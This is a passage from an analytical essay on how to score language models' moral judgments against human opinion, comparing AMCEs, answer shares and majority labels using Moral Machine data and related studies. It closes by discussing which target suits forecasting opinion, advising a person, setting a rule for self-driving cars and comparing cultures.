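A model that matches every share must also match the AMCEs. Let *s*(*a*, *b*) be the share of answers that spare group *a* over group *b*. The AMCE of being young is:

Σ *w*(*c*, *o*) × [*s*(young *c*, *o*) − *s*(old *c*, *o*)]

Here *c* is everything about the group except its age, *o* is its opponent, and *w*(*c*, *o*) is how often that combination appears. If people and the model answer the same mix of dilemmas, *w* is the same for both. If *s* is also the same for both on every pair, then every term in the sum is equal for the two, and so are their AMCEs. The same argument works for any attribute.

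If the model's shares are each off by at most 5 points, its AMCEs are each off by at most 10 points, because each term in an AMCE contains two shares.

Model W matches the human respondents' overall survival rate for every group, but not their choices between particular groups. It spares young pedestrians 15 points less often than the respondents do against old pedestrians, but 10 points more often against young passengers and 5 points more often against old passengers. These errors cancel out, as do its errors for each of the other three groups, so all four overall rates are exactly right. Adding the interaction between age and position to the target would not reveal the errors, because the interaction also depends only on these overall rates.

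Predicting each person's answer is harder than predicting how a group divides. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition with two tasks: predicting how a group of annotators divided on each item, and predicting what each annotator answered. A team that predicts every annotator's answer correctly can add up those answers to get the division, and at least two teams made their group predictions by adding up individual predictions. But a correct prediction of a 60–40 split does not show which annotators gave the majority answer.

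So a model that matches individuals' judgments also matches the shares, and a model that matches the shares also matches the AMCEs. But a model can get a perfect majority score and still miss both the shares and the AMCEs, as Model X does.

### When two measures must disagree

In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study "judge" models, which rate the output of other AI systems in place of human raters. They call two measures rank consistent if both put any two judges in the same order, whatever the human ratings are. They prove that if there is even one case where one measure improves on an item and the other does not, the two measures will rank some judges in opposite orders for some human ratings.

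Scoring models against the majority's choice and scoring them against the share of people who made that choice can favor different models, but only when a model takes the majority's side more often than people do. In a dilemma where 60% of people would spare the passengers, a model whose probability of sparing them rises from zero to 60% agrees with the majority more often and also gets closer to the human share. As the probability rises from 60% to 100%, the model still agrees with the majority more often, but it moves further from the human share.

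Many language models do exactly this when people disagree, which makes the conflict important in practice. If people are unanimous, it disappears.

The theorem applies to measures that score each item and then average the scores. It does not directly cover the AMCE distance, which averages the choices before comparing them. But the AMCE distance can still reverse the order given by either of the other targets, as the example of Models X and Z shows.

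### Decisive models can lose to a coin flip

The Moral Machine's global effect for sparing the young is 0.49. Each of these dilemmas sets young characters against old ones, so a model that always spares the young has an effect of 1.00, which is 0.51 away from the human figure. A model that chooses at random has an effect of zero, which is 0.49 away. The random model is therefore slightly closer, although respondents spared the young about three times as often as the old.

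When the majority is smaller than 75%, a model that chooses at random is closer to people than one that always takes the majority's side. This is true for both AMCEs and shares, since a 75–25 split corresponds to an AMCE of 0.50. Only two of the Moral Machine's nine effects, for species and number, are above 0.50, so the random model is closer on the other seven attributes.

We can use the rounded human effects in bin Ahmad and Takemoto to estimate the total distance for three invented models. All three have an effect of zero for the attributes that describe the situation.

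| Invented model | Effect on each of the six character attributes | Approximate distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| Always spares the side people favor | 1.00 | 1.6 |
| Flips a coin | 0 | 1.1 |
| Spares the side people favor 70% of the time | 0.40 | 0.6 |

The model in the last row gives every attribute the same weight, so it spares the fit over the unfit as often as it spares humans over pets. Yet its distance from people is about the same as that of the best of the 52 models in the 2024 study. The median open model in that study had a distance of 1.2, which is no closer to people than choosing by coin flip.

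The same penalty appears when benchmarks compare shares. Russo and colleagues tested models at temperatures of 0 and 1, and reported the results at 1 because they were closer to the human distributions. Raising the temperature doesn't change what a model has learned about morality, so part of its score depends on a setting that anyone can change.

Scoring against the majority's label can penalize a model for reproducing human disagreement. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) makes this point about accuracy and expected calibration error, which compares how confident a model is with how often it is right. The perfect copy of the five respondents is only 60% confident in five of the six dilemmas, but its more likely answer always matches the majority. It therefore looks badly underconfident, while Model X, which is always certain, looks perfectly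 calibrated.

The same paper also reports the correlation across items between the model's uncertainty and people's, to reduce the effect of overall confidence. A model can do well on this measure if it is less certain about the cases that divide people, even if it is too certain overall.

### Does a shorter distance mean better agreement?

The AMCE distance falls as model size increases. This could be because larger models have priorities more like people's, or because they have milder preferences, which also reduce the distance.

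The simplest regression in Takemoto's study of 75 configurations gives a typical distance from human judgments of about 1.4 at 1 billion parameters, 1.1 at 10 billion, 0.9 at 100 billion and 0.7 at 1,000 billion (again assuming the regression measures size in billions). A typical model therefore needs more than roughly 10 billion parameters to be closer to human judgments than a coin flip is.

Some geometry separates the two explanations. Treat the nine AMCEs as an arrow, whose length shows how strong the preferences are overall and whose direction shows their relative importance. If *M* is the length of the model's arrow, *H* the length of the human one and *θ* the angle between them, the distance *D* is given by:

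*D*² = *M*² + *H*² − 2*MH* cos *θ*

A model's *D* can fall because its arrow points closer to the human one or because the arrow's length changes. In the table of invented models, the one that always spares the favored side and the one that does so 70% of the time have arrows that point in the same direction, so their *D* values of 1.6 and 0.6 differ only because of length. That range is wider than the fall from 1.4 to 0.7 in Takemoto's regression, so milder preferences alone could in principle produce the whole trend.

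A model can't get closer to human preferences than a coin flip without some agreement with them. A coin flip's arrow has no length, so its distance from the human arrow is *H*. For a model's distance *D* to be smaller than *H*, cos *θ* must be positive, which means that the model's preferences point broadly in the human direction. The largest models in the study typically meet this condition. We can't tell from the distances whether the small models lacked the right priorities or had them in an exaggerated form.

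At least some small models seem not to have shared people's preferences. In Takemoto's 2023 study, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 leaned toward saving men over women, passengers over pedestrians and people crossing illegally over those crossing legally, all contrary to human preferences. It was also nearly neutral between humans and pets. GPT-4's preferences mostly had the same direction as people's but were too strong, and Takemoto concluded that language models may be more "uncompromising" than people. GPT-4 was still among the models closest to people, so its advantage over Llama 2 cannot have come from milder choices.

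There is also evidence that a model's distance from the human AMCEs can fall without its priorities improving. When Kwon and colleagues disrupted models with random noise, most moved closer to the human AMCEs, but noise seems unlikely to have given them a better understanding of human values.

The distances may also contain an error because, as Oh and Demberg found, the answer order in Takemoto's original dilemmas was unbalanced. A model that always gave the first answer would either match the human figure for age almost exactly or miss it by about 1, depending on the direction of the imbalance.

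Takemoto also found that larger models' distances varied less, and suggests that these models may be converging on a shared moral profile or just becoming more consistent. Weaker preferences could also explain this, because a model with weak preferences cannot be much further from people than a coin flip is, whatever those preferences are.

Takemoto has published the nine AMCEs for all 75 configurations online. Researchers could use them to calculate *M* and *θ* for each model and see which one changes with size. Until then, the safest conclusion is that the largest models share the general direction of human preferences. The reason for the steady improvement remains unclear.

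### Moral judgment studies with more than one score

*MoCa* uses several measures to compare 12 general-purpose models with people on 62 moral stories, each judged by 25 people. The agreement score sorts answers into "yes", "no" and "ambiguous", as does the score Sauter and Schirmer later adopted. The other two columns compare probabilities.

| Model | Agreement (higher is better) | Absolute difference (lower is better) | Cross-entropy (lower is better) |
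|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 41.9% | 0.31 | 1.28 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 40.3% | 0.33 | 1.49 |
| Claude v1 | 37.1% | 0.29 | 1.29 |
| davinci-002 | 32.3% | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Alpaca 7B | 32.3% | 0.32 | 0.91 |
| babbage-001 | 18.5% | 0.41 | 1.03 |

GPT-4 leads on agreement, Claude v1 on absolute difference and davinci-002 on cross-entropy. However, the researchers warn against comparing the chat models with the others, because they had to ask the chat models for an answer instead of reading off its probability.

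Among the three chat models, the ranking still reverses, with Claude v1 worst on agreement but best on absolute difference. The gaps are small, though, and each agreement score is uncertain by about nine points either way. Among the other models, davinci-002 is first or tied for first on all three measures. The choice of measure does change the bottom of the ranking, where babbage-001 has the lowest agreement of all 12 models but the third-best cross-entropy.

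The clearest reversal came from a second set of 144 stories about whether someone caused an outcome. Agreement was 41% for davinci-003, 38% for davinci-002 and 32% for Alpaca. The order was reversed on both absolute difference and cross-entropy. These judgments are about causation, but several of the stories involve broken rules and blame.

The same study also calculated AMCEs for features of the moral stories. People found a harmful act more acceptable when it also saved the person acting. Two small models, babbage-001 and curie-001, showed the same tendency, while GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the opposite one despite their high agreement with human judgments. The results for personal force were more consistent with the ranking by agreement. People tended to object to harm that involved personal force, such as pushing someone, and only GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same tendency.

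Sauter and Schirmer's scores show a similar reversal. The four models compared earlier rank in exactly opposite orders on agreement and cross-entropy. These four include the leaders on each measure, so the reversal is probably less sharp among the other 18 models.

Models that resembled people in their AMCEs, the average shifts in answers when a detail of the dilemma changes, also did not always agree with people more. Like people but unlike most models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded more to vivid descriptions of suffering and to close relationships than to a statement of the good consequences. But its agreement with people on the original dilemmas was 0.50, compared with 0.65 for GPT-4o mini.

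However, Claude's shifts, like Model W's answers, resembled people's on average but not in particular cases. When the victim was someone close, the correlation between Claude's shifts and people's was only 0.09. OpenHermes, a small model based on Mistral, had agreement of only 0.35, but its correlations of 0.52 for consequences and 0.61 for suffering were the highest of the six models that Sauter and Schirmer highlight. GPT-4o mini, which had the highest agreement, came second for suffering, with a correlation of 0.50. With only 20 dilemmas, correlations below about 0.45 are hard to distinguish from zero, so most of the other differences could be noise.

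Majority scores can also conflict with the ordering of countries that Ng and Kasneci used. A model that always helps the larger group would score very well against each country's majority but get no credit for reproducing the differences between countries.

The targets sometimes agree. In Takemoto's 2023 study, the GPT models were closer to people than PaLM 2 and Llama 2 by AMCE distance, and counting how many preferences run in the same direction as people's gives a similar result. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 each reversed at least three of the nine human preferences. The only reversal Takemoto describes for GPT-4 is a mild preference for saving less fit people. The choice between these two measures is unlikely to change which model looks better aligned when one gets several directions wrong and the other gets nearly all of them right.

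These studies contain real reversals, but most compare agreement scores with probability scores, and several of the differences are within the margin of error. None of the studies scores the same models against AMCEs, majorities and full distributions on the same large set of dilemmas. The nearest equivalent outside ethics is Hung and colleagues' work on political surveys, where models often reproduced how frequently people chose each attribute level but not which combinations they chose.

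### Toxicity, politics and other disputed labels

Researchers have found larger reversals in tasks such as rating toxic comments. Guerdan and colleagues compared five judge models with human raters, who could call a comment "very toxic", "toxic" or "not toxic or hard to say". They used several measures to choose the best judge, then checked how often its ratings and the human ratings would lead to the same decision about removing a comment.

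Some people who chose the last human option might also have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable answer, so Guerdan and colleagues repeated the comparison under different assumptions about how common this was.

| Measure used to choose the judge | Chosen judge and matching decisions if nobody would also accept "toxic" | Chosen judge and matching decisions if 40% would |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the most common rating | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 61% | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 42% |
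| Kullback–Leibler divergence, one direction | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 61% | Claude Sonnet 3.5, 42% |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence, other direction | Mistral Small, 6% | Mistral Small, 100% |
| Squared error on all ratings people would accept | Mistral Small, 6% | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 96% |

The two middle rows use the same measure of distance between distributions, but its value depends on which distribution comes first. One order heavily penalizes a model for almost never giving an answer that people often give, and the other for often giving an answer that people almost never give. The two orders can therefore select different models, even though both measure how well a model matches the distribution of human answers.

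The table also shows why no measure is always the safest. Agreement with the most common rating selects by far the better judge under one assumption and by far the worse one under the other. The published version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models. Judges chosen using standard methods that force raters to pick one answer performed up to 31% worse than those chosen by letting raters mark every reasonable answer.

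In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026), models judged arguments one at a time, while people compared them in pairs. The researchers scored each model on how well it reproduced the human ranking and on macro F1, which measures how well it sorted items into categories, with every category weighted equally. These measures only partly agreed on which models did best. Combining several models improved the ranking score over all cases, but when uncertain cases were left out, the best single models did about as well as the combinations.

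The organizers of the disagreement competition have changed their measures for related reasons. In 2023, they used F1 and cross-entropy. By 2025, they had dropped both, partly because earlier research had shown that cross-entropy can behave counterintuitively. Leonardelli and colleagues instead used the Manhattan distance for answers with no natural order. This distance adds up the absolute differences in shares. They used the Wasserstein distance for answers on a scale.

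In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, collecting three human ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than changing the measure did. With one rating per item, about 30% of decisions to allow or remove an output differed from those the whole population's ratings would have produced. Random mistakes by raters usually had less effect on which judge ranked first, because every judge was compared with the same flawed ratings.

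## What each target is good for

Because the three targets can rank the same models differently, the makers of a benchmark need a reason for choosing one. They also need a reason to score models against human opinion at all. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers that evaluated the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them, researchers compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as crowdsourced answers or expert opinion. When the standard is public opinion, the comparison relies on an argument like this:

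1. People's moral judgments are evidence of how a model should choose, or have some authority over it.
2. The survey captures those judgments.
3. A single summary of the answers preserves what matters in them.
4. A model whose answers are closer to the summary is therefore better aligned.

### When the survey leaves out the most popular answer

The Moral Machine's visitors had to save one side or the other. Bigman and Gray randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to two versions of a survey about how self-driving cars should be programmed. One version forced a choice between two groups, and the other also let people say that the car should treat both groups equally. When forced to choose, 87.7% would save women rather than men, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when it was an option.

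When people could choose equality, at most 2.1% wanted cars to favor women. So nearly all of the 87.7% who favored women when forced to choose would rather the car had no programmed preference. They broke a tie in the same direction, which would appear in a head-to-head contrast as a strong preference of about 0.75.

In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Moral Machine researchers Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) objected to the wording because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. The third option could just as accurately have described a car that would "indiscriminately kill" members of both groups.

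Bigman and Gray tried a more neutral wording with 843 Americans. In that wording, the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted the car to ignore gender (92.6%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted it to favor people who obeyed the law. Awad and colleagues note that support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

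The site's visitors also used sliders to state their preferences, with the midpoint meaning no preference. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the midpoint was the most common position for gender, fitness, pedestrians against passengers, and staying on course. People still clearly favored humans, larger groups, the young and those crossing legally. Visitors' choices and slider positions conflicted most on social status, where their choices favored executives over homeless people but their sliders favored equality.

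The two methods agree on gender, fitness and status, and disagree mainly on age. About 80% of the people in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted cars to treat children and the elderly equally, while the Moral Machine's visitors favored the young even on the sliders. Neither result is conclusive, because the wording of the first study may have made equality more attractive, and each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's earlier choices, which may have influenced where people left it.

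A model that ignores social status does what most people say they want, but it scores lower against the Moral Machine's AMCE for status. Takemoto's 2023 study excluded refusals to choose between men and women, so a model could not have earned credit for the response that 97.9% of people preferred.

Everyday dilemmas often have more than two possible answers. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added two options to each of 307 dilemmas adapted from film plots or scenarios about AI systems. One was a compromise, and the other changed the terms of the conflict, for example by considering someone left out of the original options. Five people judged each dilemma, and their top choice was one of the added options in 188 dilemmas (61%). In those dilemmas, a benchmark with only the original options would have marked as correct an answer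 that was not people's favorite.

Who writes the added options also matters. The 15 models that Choi and colleagues tested chose them in 41% of dilemmas when people had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had. Human participants chose them in 60% and 62%, respectively. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, so the dilemmas may explain part of the gap.

Choi and colleagues also report that models agreed with people more often when people preferred an added option. Models chose an added option about 66% of the time when people did, and an original option about 50% of the time when people did. But models chose added options in about 60% of all dilemmas, so we would expect agreement of about 60% in the first case and 40% in the second even if their choices were unrelated to people's. The models did only slightly better than that in both cases. The human sample was also small, with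 31 participants across the two-option and four-option experiments.

### Can most people be wrong?

Even a perfect survey would record opinions that may be mistaken. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compares moral judgment with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to math problems would reproduce their common errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. Bigman and Gray imagine a version of the Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white victims. The results might reveal a racial bias, but that would not mean people wanted self-driving cars to act on it.

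The usual reply is that a public system needs public acceptance, whether or not the public is right. Awad and colleagues argue that deaths involving self-driving cars are inevitable, but that the kinds that offend people could derail the industry. *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance* states the general point in its title. A democratic version of this reply is that people should have a say in rules that may determine whether they live.

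This is a good reason to consult people, but not necessarily to copy their choices in dilemmas. The rule a car follows needs to be acceptable, and people may reject a rule that matches their own choices, as they did with status, so it makes more sense to ask them about the rule directly. In Bigman and Gray's third study, 993 people chose between two kinds of car. One considered only features of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car had to swerve. The other also considered age, gender and status. The first kind received 89.9% of the votes.

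Public acceptance also cannot make a discriminatory rule fair. One response is the "hybrid" approach described in *Goodness behind a wheel*, which combines laypeople's intuitions with experts' views. *How does the method change what we measure?* treats dilemma surveys as a contribution to debate rather than as instructions for how cars should behave. Used this way, a survey can show where a proposed rule conflicts with common intuitions, and people can argue about which should change.

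### Judging a model's reasons

A model can give the popular answer for a bad reason, as the comparison of stated reasons on ETHICS suggested. Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors argue in *Nature* that researchers should test moral competence, not just moral performance. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the university where one co-author teaches, performance means producing appropriate answers, while competence means producing them because of morally relevant considerations. For example, protecting a surprise party may justify lying to one's spouse, but the fact that it is Tuesday does not.

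Conjoint experiments are well suited to testing whether a model ignores morally irrelevant details. Researchers could, for example, vary the day of the week in dilemmas about lying and check that none of the model's answers change. They would not need a survey of human opinion to know that the day should make no difference.

Kilov and colleagues tested whether models can work out which features matter morally. Members of the public and six models listed the morally relevant features of 12 published scenarios, weighed them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else they would need to know. Another 590 people compared the responses in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did better on four.

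The researchers then wrote 12 new scenarios without morally loaded language and hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. Three models were now significantly worse than people at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's estimated chance of beating the human response on this task fell from about 53% to 41%. Published scenarios may therefore make models look more competent because they highlight the relevant features, although some models may also have seen those scenarios in training.

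These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the experiment is more informative about benchmark design than about current AI. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* calls today's models "probably more adept at moral reasoning than the median human".

Scoring reasons still depends on human opinion. In Kilov and colleagues' experiments, members of the public judged whose reasons were better, and they did not rate professional philosophers above other people. Experts write MoReBench's checklists. According to MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence*, models met 77.5% of the checklist criteria about avoiding harm but only 41.5% of those about logical reasoning. Scoring only the final answer would not show this difference.

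Reasons can't replace verdicts as a target either, because people in the path of a car care about what it does, however good its explanation is. Snoswell and colleagues also found no paper in their survey that tested whether a model's explanation was the real basis for its decision.

### Is there a principled way to choose a summary?

Snoswell and colleagues object to treating any summary of opinion as the moral truth. Reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems, different ways of combining their views give different results, and the combined view may be inconsistent. They would rather assess whether a model is reasonable, meaning that it stays within an acceptable range of verdicts, gives adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes understandable mistakes. Only 10 of the 69 papers assessed whether verdicts fell within an acceptable range.

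Someone has to decide what is acceptable, and opinion surveys can help. Approval of an act by 40% of people is some evidence that reasonable people can disagree about it. If only 1% approve, the act deserves closer scrutiny, though the 1% could be right.

Snoswell and colleagues also say there is no way to choose among methods of combining opinions. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, partly answers this. Theorists state the properties they want a method to have and work out which methods have them, rather than looking for one correct method. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that social choice theory should guide how developers deal with diverse human feedback.

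One such property is that rewording an option should not change the result. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule lacks this property, which matters for language models because they can phrase the same answer in many ways. Suppose 100 people compare three pieces of advice, A, B and C. Sixty prefer B to A, 80 prefer A to C, and 65 prefer B to C. The Borda rule gives an option one point each time a person prefers it to another option, so B wins with 125 points to A's 120. If the survey includes C twice, in slightly different words, A gets another 80 points and B another 65, so A wins by 200 to 190, although nobody's opinion has changed. A majority still prefers B to each of the other options.

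The same thing could happen if a benchmark offered two versions of a compromise. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives each answer less weight when many others resemble it, but researchers still have to judge which answers count as similar.

Theory can show what a rule does, but whether that is desirable depends on what the rule is for. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule favors broadly acceptable options over those with both strong support and strong opposition. That may be desirable when choosing a public policy, but it is a flaw when forecasting how people will vote.

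### Forecasting opinion

The full distribution is probably the best target for predicting how people will answer a question. A model should estimate what share of people will choose each answer and be scored on its accuracy. If the aim is to predict survey responses, the target should include people's random mistakes, because future responses will contain such mistakes too. Researchers should correct for them first if they want to predict people's settled views.

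A defender of the majority target could say that sometimes only the winner matters, as in a referendum. A forecast of 49% support when the true figure is 51% is only two percentage points off, but it gets the result wrong. When only the winner matters, the benchmark should score predictions of the winner.

AMCEs can help predict opinion about a dilemma nobody has answered yet, provided that the attributes do not interact too strongly.

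### Advising one person

Suppose someone who promised never to move an elderly parent into a care home asks a chatbot whether to do it. Knowing that 70% of people would move the parent would be useful, but it wouldn't settle what this person should do. Any of the three targets that summarizes other people's choices is therefore the wrong standard for judging the advice. A better standard is whether the advice helps the user act on values they would endorse after reflection.

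Developers can try to learn those values. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that estimate a user's preferences from a handful of choices by assuming that each person's preferences are a different mix of the same few components. They warn that this personalization could narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views. Snoswell and colleagues want models to adapt to users only within reasonable limits, and found that just 13 of the 69 papers checked whether models could adapt at all.

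The full distribution is the most useful of the three targets here, because an adviser who knows it can tell the user how divided people are. The majority target is also useful, because the model has a reason to hesitate if nearly everyone condemns what a user wants to do. An AMCE calculated from the user's own choices could summarize their priorities, but a few answers would give only a rough estimate.

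A good adviser also asks for missing information and suggests options the user has not considered. Only three of the 69 papers tested whether models ask for missing information. Choi and colleagues examined the second ability by having evaluators compare compromises written by people and by three models. GPT-5's compromises won 58% of their comparisons overall, while people's won 29%. A benchmark in which models only choose between fixed options cannot measure either ability.

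### Setting one rule for everyone

A fleet of self-driving cars needs a rule that applies to everyone. The argument for majority rule is strongest here, as long as people vote on complete rules and can choose one that ignores personal features. If they voted on each part of a rule separately, the winning parts could combine into a rule that most people oppose. Majority rule also produces a predictable rule, whereas matching the distribution of judgments would mean choosing victims partly at random.

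Noothigattu and colleagues' voting system was an early attempt to give the public this kind of say, but it decided each dilemma separately instead of letting people choose a rule. It also learned from forced choices, so its decisions could have reflected preferences that visitors rejected when they used the sliders, such as the preference for high-status people.

Supporters of the Borda rule would object that a bare majority could impose a rule that everyone else finds intolerable, when almost everyone would accept a different one. The objection is serious when there are several rules to choose from. Supporters of AMCEs could add that a vote on rules does not show which features people care about most, which people drafting a rule need to know. Both methods could help draft the options before a final vote.

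No voting method reliably protects minorities, so some limits should be set before any vote. A government can set such limits without basing them on a survey, as Germany did in its ethics code for automated driving, which Bigman and Gray cite in support of equal treatment.

### Representing a divided population

If a model is meant to reflect the range of opinion, for example by simulating a public consultation, the full distribution of human judgments is the natural target. Scoring against it can also reveal what Halpern and colleagues call preference collapse, in which training concentrates a model's answers on a few highly rated responses and amplifies majority views.

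But a model that simulates a population sometimes has to match more than the split on each question. Suppose people divide 60–40 on each of two dilemmas. The same 40% might be in the minority both times, or the two minorities might have no members in common, in which case 80% of people are in the minority once and nobody is twice. The model should treat these cases differently, even though the split on each question is the same.

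Halpern and colleagues describe a way to represent such disagreement with several reward models. Each model makes consistent choices, and their combined choices match the population's. But researchers need several answers from each person to find out which views the same people tend to hold.

Defenders of the other targets can point out that collecting dozens of answers to every dilemma is expensive. Reproducing the disagreement also won't settle what to do if the consultation has to end in a decision.

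### Comparing cultures

AMCEs are most useful for comparing countries. Many countries in the Moral Machine data share a preference but differ in how strongly they hold it. AMCEs capture this difference, which a majority target does not. Marginal means also capture it for attributes with more than two levels.

A defender of majority rule could reply that differences in strength are less trustworthy than differences in direction, because they may only reflect how carefully people answered. Supporters of distributional matching could object that two countries with the same AMCE may be divided in very different ways. Researchers can address both objections by repeating some questions to measure reliability and by collecting many answers to a smaller set of shared dilemmas.

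Shared dilemmas may still leave out what matters most in a particular place. Haas and colleagues suggest that testing moral competence may require a global effort to develop evaluations specific to each culture. Results from different tests would be hard to compare, so a benchmark could use shared dilemmas to compare countries and local dilemmas to judge how well a model serves each one.
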